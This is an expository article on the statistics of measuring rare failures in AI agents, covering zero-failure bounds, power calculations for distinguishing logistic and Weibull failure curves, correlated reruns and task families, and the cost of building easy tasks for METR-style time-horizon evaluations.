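An agent that fails 1% of tasks has a 5% chance of passing all 299, and one that fails 0.5% has a 22% chance. Passing all 299 therefore multiplies the odds of the 1% rate against the 0.5% rate by 5%/22%, or about 0.22. A tester who began with even odds would still think there was an 18% chance that the agent fails 1% of tasks. Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 tasks without a failure, and reducing them a hundredfold takes 915.

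| Clean tasks needed to reduce the odds of p, compared with p/2 | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right factor depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If using a bad agent is 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a good one, and the tester starts with even odds, Kaur calculates that the tester should require the hundredfold reduction. With 100,000 independent trials, a tester can't achieve even a twofold reduction for rates below about 1 in 70,000. These requirements are strict partly because the alternative is only half the suspected rate. If the plausible alternative to 1% is 0.1%, 299 clean tasks reduce the odds fifteenfold.

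Prior beliefs can also reduce the number of tasks needed, but the reduction is only as reliable as the beliefs. Winkler and colleagues show that when no failures have been observed, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior, even among priors that statisticians regard as neutral. A prior that treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely requires 298 tasks without a failure to put 95% of the probability below 1%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and requires only about 190. In the contrast-dye example, a prior based on the old dye's record lowers the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. A tester of AI agents has no such record. The obvious source of a prior for easy tasks is a failure model fitted to harder ones, but these models differ in the failure rates they predict for easy tasks.

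Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit as an estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate is no more than 0.023%, and using that figure gives the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using a best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%, so the upper limit understated her risk. Similarly, if its agent passed all 299 test requests, the company with 1,000 refund requests a day should not expect ten errors a day. Ten is close to the highest plausible number given the test, and the actual number is probably lower.

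### What this means for task suites

METR's 66 very short SWAA tasks are fewer than the 299 needed to show a failure rate below 1%. If an agent attempted each one once and passed them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 4.4%. With a single failure, the upper limit would be 7.0%. Even a perfect score on all 228 tasks in the suite would leave a limit of 1.3%, which would apply to the suite's mixture of tasks rather than the easy ones alone. Counting eight clean runs of each SWAA task as 528 separate results would give a limit of 0.57% by the rule of three, but that figure is too low because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

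In a note on the limitations of time horizons (METR, January 2026), Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each time bucket (a range of human times), almost exactly the number the zero-failure bound gives for a 1% failure rate. Kwa stressed diversity because a narrow set of tasks could miss the type that an agent fails in actual use, and added that the share of scoring errors would have to be far below 1%. If each bucket covered one doubling of human time, the range from 10 seconds to about 10 minutes would need six buckets and 1,800 tasks, roughly eight times as many as in the whole suite. The same reasoning gives about 3,000 tasks per bucket for a 99.9% horizon.

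Three hundred tasks per bucket is enough to show that a very reliable agent fails less than 1% of the time in that bucket. It is harder to find how long tasks take people when the agent's failure rate reaches 1%. Suppose an agent fails 3 of 300 tasks that take people 2.4 minutes. The observed rate is 1%, but the exact confidence interval runs from 0.21% to 2.9%. On a logistic curve with the slope from the ten-hour example, the 99% horizon could be from about 40 seconds to 16 minutes. Combining several buckets would narrow the range, but requires assuming a shape for the curve that connects them.

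## How many tasks does it take to tell two failure models apart?

For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, about 400 independent six-minute tasks or 530 one-minute tasks are enough to tell the logistic and Weibull curves apart, provided that both predictions are fixed in advance. In practice, testers estimate the curves from data, and they need thousands of tasks because a refitted curve can match failures that the original did not predict. These figures and those below assume a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.

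### One agent and two fixed predictions

In the ten-hour example, the logistic curve predicts that the agent fails 0.49% of one-minute tasks and the Weibull curve predicts 1.48%. A tester can run the agent on n such tasks and reject the logistic prediction if the agent fails too many of them. This is a one-sample test, because the tester measures only one failure rate, and it is one-sided, because only an excess of failures counts against the logistic curve.

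Call the logistic prediction p₀ and the Weibull prediction p₁. The number of failures varies by chance around np₀ or np₁, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For a 5% false-positive rate, the cutoff must be 1.645 standard deviations above the number expected under the logistic curve. For 80% power, it must also be 0.842 standard deviations below the number expected under the Weibull curve. Both conditions hold when

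n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The formula gives about 470 one-minute tasks, but it relies on the bell curve, and exact binomial probabilities raise the answer to 533. The tester rejects the logistic prediction if the agent fails six or more of these tasks. The agent would fail 2.6 on average if the logistic curve is right and 7.9 if the Weibull curve is right.

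The number of tasks needed depends on which prediction the tester is trying to reject. Rejecting the Weibull prediction in favour of the logistic one takes 616 tasks, with no more than four failures. The constant-hazard curve is much easier to test. It predicts that the agent fails 0.7% of six-minute tasks, while the Weibull curve predicts 4.3%. If the Weibull curve is right, 99 tasks are enough to reject the constant-hazard curve.

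### What each pass and each failure contributes

The likelihood ratio shows where the evidence comes from. It is the probability of the results under one prediction divided by their probability under the other, and it multiplies whatever odds the tester began with. After x failures in n tasks, the ratio in favour of the Weibull curve is

(p₁ / p₀)ˣ × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ˣ

On one-minute tasks, each failure multiplies the odds in favor of the Weibull curve by 3.05, and each pass multiplies them by 0.990. About 111 passes cancel one failure, because both curves predict a pass almost every time.

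The likelihood ratio also shows that a borderline result is weak evidence. With six failures in 533 tasks, the test rejects the logistic curve, but the odds in favour of the Weibull curve are multiplied by only four. Eight failures, about the number the Weibull curve predicts, multiply them by 38. Five failures are too few to reject the logistic curve, but still favour the Weibull curve slightly. A tester should therefore report the likelihood ratio along with the test result.

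### Comparing two measured rates

A different design is needed when neither rate is known beforehand, as when a tester compares two agents. This is a two-sample test, and each agent needs

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two agents' failure rates. The value 1.960 is for a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction. A one-sided test uses 1.645 and needs about a fifth fewer tasks.

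Kaur calculated that distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per group with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. Both figures follow from the formula. By comparison, showing that an agent with a true rate of 0.5% is below a fixed level of 1% takes about 1,940 tasks. None of the eight red-team test suites that Kaur examined was large enough to reliably distinguish those two rates. Their power ranged from 15% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100.

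Measuring both rates takes an especially large number of tasks when failures are rare. Suppose one agent fails two tasks and the other fails none. If the agents are equally reliable, two failures will both come from the same agent half the time, so this result is very weak evidence of a difference. When only one agent fails, it must fail at least six tasks for the difference to be significant in an exact two-sided test. In a one-sample test, two failures can be enough, because the tester already knows that even two would be unlikely under the lower predicted rate.

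Testing both agents on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because tasks that both agents fail no longer add to the uncertainty about the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for this paired design. With one run per task, the formula replaces the two variances above with the variance of the difference between the agents' scores. In Miller's worked example, detecting a gap of three percentage points takes 969 questions.

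Pairing helps more when the two agents fail more of the same tasks. In the most favourable case, the better agent fails only tasks that the worse one also fails. Comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5% then takes about 1,560 shared tasks instead of 4,670. For 0.1% and 0.01%, pairing saves at most 18%, because the better agent has so few failures that little overlap is possible.

Many published rankings do not meet this standard. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that one public leaderboard had too few questions to separate 11 of 40 pairs of AI systems, and another had too few to separate 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in its top ten. Kotawala also found that a common shortcut, calculating the sample size for separate groups and then scaling it down for correlation, is wrong by about a factor of two when the systems are close.

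### Hamilton's 10,000 to 20,000 tasks

In the best-known estimate, Hamilton (2026) wrote that distinguishing the two curves would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally somewhat independent of each other. He gave no calculation. He also gave the failure rate as 0.01% under both models, which must be a mistake, since no number of tasks could show a difference between equal rates.

He most likely meant failure rates of 0.1% for the Weibull model and 0.01% for the logistic one. A two-sided, two-sample test of those rates needs about 10,650 tasks per group, or 21,300 in total, and these two numbers are close to the two ends of his range. If he meant 0.01% and 0.001%, the same test would need more than 100,000 tasks per group. This is a reconstruction, and he may have reached his figure another way.

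If the reconstruction is right, Hamilton's figure applies to a harder problem than the one he posed. A tester choosing between two curves for a single agent needs to measure only one rate. With a one-sided, one-sample test, it takes 2,994 tasks to reject a prediction of 0.01% when the true rate is 0.1%, and the tester rejects it if there are at least two failures. It takes 4,742 tasks to reject a prediction of 0.1% when the true rate is 0.01%, and the tester rejects it if there is at most one failure.

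Failure rates this low also require extremely easy tasks. In the ten-hour example, the logistic model predicts a 0.01% failure rate only for tasks that take a person about half a second, for which the Weibull model predicts 0.09%. The agent would need a 50% horizon of about 1,070 hours, or half a working year, for the models to predict those rates on one-minute tasks. A tester can distinguish the curves for a less capable agent by using longer tasks, on which failures are more common.

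### Which tasks separate the curves best

The table gives the number of tasks needed at each length for a one-sided, one-sample test to reject the logistic prediction if the Weibull curve is right. All the tasks in a test have the same length.

| Human time | Logistic failure rate | Weibull failure rate | Tasks needed (formula) | Tasks needed (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.11% | 0.51% | 830 | 1,085 |
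| 1 minute | 0.49% | 1.5% | 470 | 533 |
| 6 minutes | 2.1% | 4.3% | 360 | 396 |
| 1 hour | 13% | 16% | 750 | about 770 |
| 5 hours | 36.0% | 36.7% | 27,000 | about 27,000 |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 100 hours | 87% | 94% | 135 | 129 |

Among tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, moderately easy ones of about six minutes are the most useful. The Weibull curve predicts a failure rate twice the logistic one at six minutes and 4.6 times at ten seconds, so each failure on a ten-second task is about twice as informative, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. But under the Weibull curve, failures are more than eight times as rare on ten-second tasks as on six-minute ones, so the tester has to run far more tasks to see enough of them. On one-hour tasks, failures are plentiful, but each one multiplies the odds by only 1.24.

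The same counts apply to other agents if the task lengths are adjusted. When the two curves have the same 50% horizon and the same slope at that point, a given logistic failure rate always corresponds to the same Weibull rate. For every agent, the best tasks for telling the curves apart are therefore those on which the logistic curve predicts about 2% failures and the Weibull curve about 4%. With the horizons and slopes that Zhao fitted to METR's data, these tasks take people a little over one minute for Claude Opus 4.6, three minutes for GPT-5.2 and five minutes for Gemini 3 Pro.

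Very long tasks are the most informative. The Weibull curve predicts that the agent passes 6% of 100-hour tasks, while the logistic curve predicts 13%. A single pass therefore roughly halves the odds of the Weibull curve relative to the logistic, and 129 tasks are enough to tell the curves apart. But one person working full time would need more than six years to do 129 tasks of that length, compared with 40 hours for 396 six-minute tasks. The 228-task suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

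Testers could estimate the human times instead of measuring them, but the test is sensitive to errors in the estimates. When METR compared estimates with measured times, about 80% were within a factor of four. Suppose tasks estimated at 100 hours would really take people 50 hours. An agent that follows the Weibull curve would pass 16% of them, more than the 13% that the logistic curve predicts for 100 hours, so the result would point to the wrong curve. The same mistake matters less on easy tasks. If six-minute tasks really take three minutes, the Weibull agent would fail 2.8% of them, which is still above the logistic prediction of 2.1%.

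### When the curves are themselves estimates

These counts are too low for a real study, because nobody knows an agent's true 50% horizon or slope. METR's confidence intervals for the horizon often extend a factor of two in either direction. With a horizon of five hours instead of ten, a logistic curve predicts that the agent fails 3.7% of six-minute tasks, which is close to the 4.3% that the Weibull curve predicts with a ten-hour horizon. Telling those two predictions apart would take about 7,400 six-minute tasks instead of about 400.

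The predictions also depend on choices in the analysis. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%. In the same research note, METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could lower these horizons by up to 35% and double the 80% horizons. Published 80% horizons are not an independent check on the shape of the curve because, as METR points out, a two-parameter logistic curve is too inflexible to estimate them separately from the 50% horizon.

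A more basic problem is that the new results can change the fit. Suppose the agent fails 17 of 396 six-minute tasks, as the Weibull curve predicts. The logistic curve also predicts 4.3% failures if its slope is lowered from 0.83 to 0.67 and the horizon stays at ten hours. The test would therefore reject the logistic curve with a slope of 0.83, but not the logistic model itself.

The new curve does predict more failures on one-hour tasks, 17.5% against 16.0% for the Weibull curve. Detecting that difference would take about 4,000 one-hour tasks, and the supporter could then adjust the horizon as well.

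To test the model itself, the tester has to look for a difference that no choice of horizon and slope can remove. On a graph of the log odds of failure against the logarithm of human time, every logistic curve is a straight line, while the Weibull curve bends upwards. In the example, the Weibull curve's slope is 0.6 for very short tasks, 0.83 at ten hours and steeper beyond that. Because a straight line can pass through any two points, the tester needs results from at least three task lengths to detect the bend.

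Suppose the tester uses tasks of one minute, five hours and 30 hours. Under the Weibull curve, the slope is 0.64 between the first two lengths and 0.88 between the last two, while under any logistic curve the two slopes are equal. The observed log odds at each length have a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)), which gives the uncertainty in the difference between the slopes. Detecting this difference with a one-sided test takes about 1,900 tasks, made up of 650 of one minute, 680 of five hours and 570 of 30 hours. If no task can be longer than ten hours, the slope changes less and the total rises to nearly 11,000. That is similar to Hamilton's figure, though for a different reason.

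A statistical example shows how poorly a badly chosen set of task lengths can distinguish two models. Jones and Meng (2019), in *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design*, studied how to tell two S-shaped curves apart when the position and slope of each are unknown. One was the complementary log-log curve, the form the Weibull model takes on a logarithmic time scale, and the other was the probit, which is similar to the logistic curve. They used 500 pass-or-fail observations, 100 at each of five points, and averaged the statistical power over many possible positions and slopes.

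In one of their cases, spacing the five points evenly gave a power of only 7%, barely more than the 5% false-positive rate. Both curves rose from near 0 to near 1 over a short range, so most of the observations fell where the outcome was almost certain under either curve. The best arrangement, with points in the steep middle section as well as in the tails, raised the power to 44%. The curves hardly differ in the middle, but a discrepancy in the tails is informative only once observations in the middle have fixed the curves' position and slope. For AI agents, this means testing on enough moderately difficult tasks as well as a large number of easy ones.

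Jones and Meng also warn that a design chosen to separate two particular curves can work poorly if neither is right. That could happen here. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and the six-minute tasks that look most efficient in the table fall in that range. An unexpected failure rate on those tasks might reflect the flat stretch and provide little evidence about either curve. Including several task lengths on both sides of the range would reduce power somewhat, but the tester could then see whether both models were wrong.

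### Using simulation to size a study

No short formula gives the number of tasks needed for a study with several task lengths, unknown slopes and uncertain human times, so researchers usually simulate the study repeatedly before collecting any data.

The tester first fits both curves to the agent's existing results and chooses a trial set of tasks, such as 500 of one minute, 300 of one hour and 200 of ten hours. A computer then randomly generates passes and failures for these tasks from the fitted logistic curve, refits both curves to the simulated results, and records how much better the Weibull curve fits. After several thousand repetitions, the tester sets the cutoff at the value that only 5% of the simulations exceed.

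Next, the computer generates results from the fitted Weibull curve and analyses them in the same way. The share of these simulations that exceed the cutoff is the power. If it is below 80%, the tester adds tasks or changes the mix of lengths and tries again. Because both curves are refitted every time, the calculation accounts for how well each can adjust to fit unexpected failures.

The tester can also add random errors to the human times in the simulation, or make results agree within task families. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, offers a simple version for comparing two AI systems. The user sets what share of test items have linked results because they are easy or hard for both systems. Zhao used simulation to check a related method on the sets of tasks that two agents had attempted. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so in 88% to 95% of the simulations.

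Choosing the number of tasks from a single pair of fitted curves is risky, because the agent's true horizon and slope may make the models harder to distinguish. It is safer to repeat the procedure for many plausible horizons and slopes, then choose a number of tasks that gives adequate power for most of them. If existing data leave the slope very uncertain, it may be worth running a preliminary study of moderately difficult tasks first.

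## Can repeated runs or similar tasks stand in for new tasks?

Repeated runs can stand in for new tasks if the agent's failures are random and could happen on any task. If the agent fails the same few tasks every time, rerunning the tasks it passes doesn't show how common the failing tasks are. Similar tasks have the same problem to a lesser degree. The minimum of 299 passes in a row to show a failure rate below 1% therefore refers to 299 separate tasks, and reaching that number with repeated runs usually provides much weaker evidence.

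### Two agents that each fail 1% of the time

One agent might fail at random on 1% of its runs, whatever the task. Another might fail only on the 1% of tasks that contain something it always gets wrong, such as a date format it misreads. A company that gives either agent a stream of new tasks will see one failure in a hundred on average.

A tester now runs each agent ten times on each of 300 tasks. Each agent should fail about 30 of its 3,000 runs. The reruns make the agents easy to tell apart, because the first agent's failures will be scattered over about 29 tasks, while the second agent's will all fall on about three tasks, with ten failures each.

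Repeated runs help much less when the tester sees no failures. The first agent has less than one chance in a trillion of passing all 3,000 runs. The second has a 5% chance, the same as if it had attempted each task once, because it passes every run if the suite contains none of the tasks it fails. A clean record therefore puts an upper limit of about 0.1% on the share of runs with random failures, but only about 1% on the share of tasks with persistent failures, and lowering that second limit requires new tasks.

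### The effective number of tasks

Most agents fall somewhere between these two. The effective number of tasks shows how much their repeated runs are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. ρ is 0 for the agent that fails at random and 1 for the agent that always fails the same tasks. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that an agent will fail a task again after failing it once.

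The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the failure rate is p, each run has a variance of p(1 − p) and a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each of the m − 1 other runs of the same task. The variance of the average is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs, so N runs estimate the failure rate as precisely as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs would.

With 300 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000/5.5, or about 545 independent trials. Adding more runs of the same tasks can't raise that number above the number of tasks divided by ρ, or 600 here.

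| Correlation ρ | 300 tasks, 1 run each | 300 tasks, 10 runs each | 300 tasks, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 300 | 1,579 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 545 | 600 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 411 | 429 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

A fixed number of runs gives the most precise estimate when spread over as many different tasks as possible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs in which differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

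In their example, a new task costs no more than another run, which is rarely true. If making a task costs C and running it once costs c, the most economical number of runs per task is √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. When making a task costs 100 times as much as running it, the best number is ten runs if ρ is 0.5 and about three if ρ is 0.9.

The effective number of trials works well for error bars on an average. It is less safe when there are no failures, because ρ can't be estimated from runs that all succeed. A tester who assumes a correlation of 0.5 would calculate an effective number of 545 and report an upper limit of 0.55%. Only the 1% limit, based on the 300 tasks, holds for any correlation.

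### How often do repeated runs agree?

Researchers have measured the correlation between runs of the same task for several agents, and it is usually large. Mustahsan and colleagues ran search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test that requires tools and several steps of reasoning. On the hardest questions, the correlation was 0.30 for an agent using GPT-4o, which was right 6.6% of the time, and 0.63 for an agent using GPT-5, which was right 44% of the time. The GPT-5 agent's correlation was 0.75 or more on the easier questions. At 0.75, ten runs of a question give about as much information as 1.3 independent trials.

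Nguyen and Fithian found similar agreement in METR's data. An agent's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent after accounting for human time. The GPT-5 agent described earlier gave the same result every time on about two-thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.7. If that correlation held across the suite, eight runs of all 228 tasks would be equivalent to about 310 independent trials, not 1,824, even before accounting for similarity between tasks.

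Individual runs can still differ a lot. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. They ran six coding agents ten times per task at each of two settings. An agent's overall score was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher in its best run than in its worst.

Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should make an AI system give the same output each time. The variation came from small numerical differences in how the computers process each request. In one case, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run searched a single file and failed to solve the problem, while the other searched a whole directory and solved it.

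Bjarnason and colleagues measured consistency with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has passed c of its m runs on a task, the task's pass^k is C(c, k)/C(m, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only passes. The overall pass^k is the average over tasks.

One agent passed 34.4% of its runs. Its pass^5, the chance of passing the same task five times in a row, was 15.5%. It would have been 0.5% if every task had been equally hard for the agent. A stronger agent passed 63.5% of its runs and had a pass^5 of 49.1%. If failure rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, these figures imply that the correlation between runs of the same task was about 0.55 for the first agent and 0.7 for the second.

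The results were similar for agents that operate ordinary desktop and web software. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent using GPT-5 ten times on each task in the OSWorld suite. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time, so it had both successes and failures on about 42% of the tasks.

Part of the inconsistency came from the tasks themselves. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the scoring criteria explicit, the agent's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. When they made cosmetic changes to the computer environment between runs, the pass^3 of an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61% to 56%. Reruns under identical conditions can therefore miss failures that a user would encounter.

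All these agents failed often, and their correlations may not apply to an agent that fails one easy task in a thousand. At moderate success rates, much of the agreement between runs comes from tasks that are either well within the agent's ability or well beyond it. When the tasks are easy, almost all of them are within its ability. The few failures could be random slips, which would make ρ close to 0, or could come from unusual tasks that the agent always gets wrong, which would make ρ close to 1.

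A measure such as pass^10 could distinguish these agents, since it would be about 90% for the agent that randomly fails 1% of runs and 99% for the agent that always fails 1% of tasks. But the tester would need to see enough failures to estimate it.

### Why a few failures reveal little about correlation

Suppose an agent attempts 300 tasks once each and fails three. The tester reruns those three tasks many times, and the agent fails every run. Because three tasks are a small sample, the share of the agent's failures that are persistent could still be as low as 37%, by the exact method used for failure rates. If the agent instead passes every rerun, the share could be as high as 63%.

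More reruns do not narrow this range, because they only measure the same three tasks more precisely. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates of the correlation stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks and after at least 32 on complex reasoning. Their agents failed many different questions, so the estimates did not depend on two or three unusual ones.

### Task families

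The same formula applies to similar tasks, with m as the number of tasks in a family and ρ as the correlation between them. For example, one of METR's task families is making crossword puzzles of different sizes.

The 66 SWAA tasks belong to five families: choosing a file, deciding which team should investigate an alert, deciding how to handle a request, completing a word of code, and doing simple arithmetic. If the correlation within families were only 0.2, the 66 tasks would be equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

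When the tester also repeats each task, both correlations matter. If each family has k tasks with r runs each, the divisor becomes

1 + (r − 1)ρ₁ + r(k − 1)ρ₂

where ρ₁ is the correlation between runs of the same task and ρ₂ is the correlation between runs of different tasks in the same family. Suppose 300 tasks form 60 families of five, with ρ₁ at 0.5 and ρ₂ at 0.2. One run of each task is worth about 167 independent trials. Ten runs of each raise this to only 222, which is still fewer than the number of tasks.

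Results from other agents cannot stand in for new tasks either. Kwa and colleagues found that different agents tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. A suite that happens to contain unusually easy tasks will therefore make all the agents look more reliable than they are.

### Clustered standard errors

Several methods allow for these correlations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* introduced clustered standard errors to AI testing from the social sciences. The tester subtracts the average score s̄ from each task's score s, adds up the differences within each family, and squares each family's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of tasks n:

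SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over families of (Σ over the family's tasks of (s − s̄))² )

If the scores in a family tend to be high or low together, their differences from the mean add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

The correction can be large. Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On a test of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error almost doubled, and the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

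The correction is unstable when there are few failures. Suppose an agent fails 3 of 300 tasks, and the tasks form 60 families of five. The clustered standard error is 0.56 percentage points if the failures are in three different families and 0.99 if they are all in one. If the agent fails no tasks, the clustered standard error is zero, and the ordinary formula has the same defect.

### METR's weights and bootstrap

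When METR fits its curves, it reduces the influence of large task families by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times.

This weighting is a compromise between treating all the tasks as independent and treating each family as a single task. If all families have the same average failure rate, METR's weights give the most precise estimate when the correlation within a family is 1/(√k + 1), or 0.2 for a family of 16. When METR dropped the weights, time horizons changed by less than 10%. The choice of weights could matter more for rare failures, because a failure on a task with no relatives counts four times as much as one on a task in a family of 16.

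The weights affect the estimate itself, and METR uses a bootstrap to measure the estimate's uncertainty. METR resamples families, tasks and runs, then recalculates the weights and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. Because METR draws whole families first, the interval reflects the chance of having picked different families. Extra runs therefore barely narrow the interval, whereas extra tasks can narrow it considerably. When METR (2026) expanded its suite, the interval's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon.

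For rare failures, the bootstrap intervals are too narrow even when the agent has failed a task. If the agent fails one task in a suite of 79 families with one task each, about 37% of the bootstrap samples will leave out that task and contain no failures. Hardly any will include it more than three times, so the interval runs from 0 to 3.8%, while the exact upper limit is 6.9%.

### Predicting results on new families

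When METR compared the curves, it left out a whole family of tasks at a time, which checks predictions without assuming that tasks in the same family are independent. If METR had left out single tasks, a curve could have scored well because it had already been fitted to nearly identical ones. The check is weak for very short tasks because SWAA has only five families to leave out.

Nguyen and Fithian instead built the correlations into a statistical model. It has three layers:

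- Each task has a difficulty that depends on its human time, plus a random amount shared by its family and another specific to the task.
- The difficulty and the agent's ability give a predicted success rate. The agent's actual success rate on the task is drawn from a beta distribution centred on that prediction, because an agent can be unusually good or bad at a particular task.
- The results of the agent's runs are independent once its actual success rate is fixed.

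The number of passes on a task then follows a beta-binomial distribution, so it varies more than it would if the runs were independent. The distribution's correlation parameter measures only the agreement between runs that remains after accounting for the task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this parameter from METR's data but did not report its value.

METR tried a simpler beta-binomial model with no family effects and assumed a correlation of 0.1, which looks too low. For tasks at an agent's 50% horizon, a correlation of 0.1 implies that fewer than 10% would have the same result on every run, but about two-thirds did for the GPT-5 agent. METR presented the model as one of several quick alternatives and did not try to estimate the correlation.

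Models like these use the data more fully than the other methods, but their estimates for very easy tasks are doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian's model has a single correlation parameter for all agents and all difficulty levels. Tasks that an agent always passes contain little information about that parameter, so the harder tasks largely determine it. Using the model to estimate failure rates near zero means assuming that agents fail easy tasks in the same pattern as hard ones.

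### Independence depends on the claim

Whether reruns count as independent depends on what the tester wants to claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from an AI system giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If only a particular set of questions matters, as in a driving test with published questions, the tester need only consider prediction noise and can reduce it as far as they like with reruns. A claim about a broader ability is also subject to data noise, which reruns do not reduce.

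METR moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to a widely used framework called Inspect, and ran five agents on the same tasks under both. Every agent's horizon under one system was well within the interval for the other. But METR pointed out that those intervals were too wide for comparing the two systems, because they included uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which was the same under both. When it compared results task by task, two of the agents did significantly better under Vivaria.

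Reruns also help compare two agents on the same questions, because much of the data noise cancels out. Wang estimated that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two AI systems must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different in an ordinary comparison. Pairing the results by question and averaging over many runs reduces this to 2–4 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that nine runs per agent are typically enough to detect a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified. That count applies only to a claim about the benchmark's 500 problems, because it doesn't account for the possibility that the improvement would be smaller on a different 500.

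For very easy tasks, the answer depends greatly on which claim is being made. Suppose an agent passes all eight runs of each of the 66 SWAA tasks.

| Claim | What must be independent | Number | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely fails these 66 tasks | Runs | 528 | 0.57% |
| It rarely fails tasks from these five families | Tasks | 66 | 4.4% |
| It rarely fails single-step software tasks of any kind | Families | 5 | 45% |

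The tester could lower the first limit to 0.1% by running each task 46 times, provided the runs share no memory and no temporary fault affects many of them at once. The third limit is a worst case because it allows for an agent that passes every task in some families and fails every task in others. Real agents are unlikely to be so extreme on tasks this simple, so the true uncertainty is probably much smaller. But the tester would need tasks from new families to show this, because more runs or more tasks from the same five families cannot.

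## Why is data on easy tasks costly to collect?

Data on easy tasks is costly mainly because the tasks are expensive to create. An agent can usually attempt a one-minute task for less than a dollar, but first someone has to think of a task unlike the others, build the files and tools it needs, write a scoring rule and measure how long it takes people. By a rough estimate, 3,000 such tasks, about the minimum for showing a failure rate below 0.1%, would cost $1 million, almost all of it spent before an agent attempts any of them.

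### Costs that grow with the number of tasks

METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon partly because very short tasks are hard to design. A one-minute task leaves little room for variety. For example, once a tester has asked which of four files is a shell script, asking which of four is a spreadsheet adds little information.

Even a short task also needs an environment and a scorer, and it may need more work after it is built. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed or changed 68 tasks (40% of the original suite).

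Timing people is the best-documented cost. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. At $143.61 an hour, the rate they use elsewhere for a Google engineer, that work would be worth about $363,000. Nearly all of those hours went to 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. METR calculates human time from successful attempts, so each usable measurement took almost nine hours of work. Kwa later wrote that the team did the least work that would give a sound result, because building tasks and timing people were both very expensive.

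Short tasks need far fewer hours, and people rarely fail them, but they are harder to time accurately. METR's usual setup adds between a few seconds and a few tens of seconds to each attempt. That hardly matters on an eight-hour task, but 20 extra seconds would lengthen a one-minute task by a third. For the SWAA tasks, METR therefore built a separate web application that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when the person chose an answer. METR employees did the timing, with three or four attempts per task.

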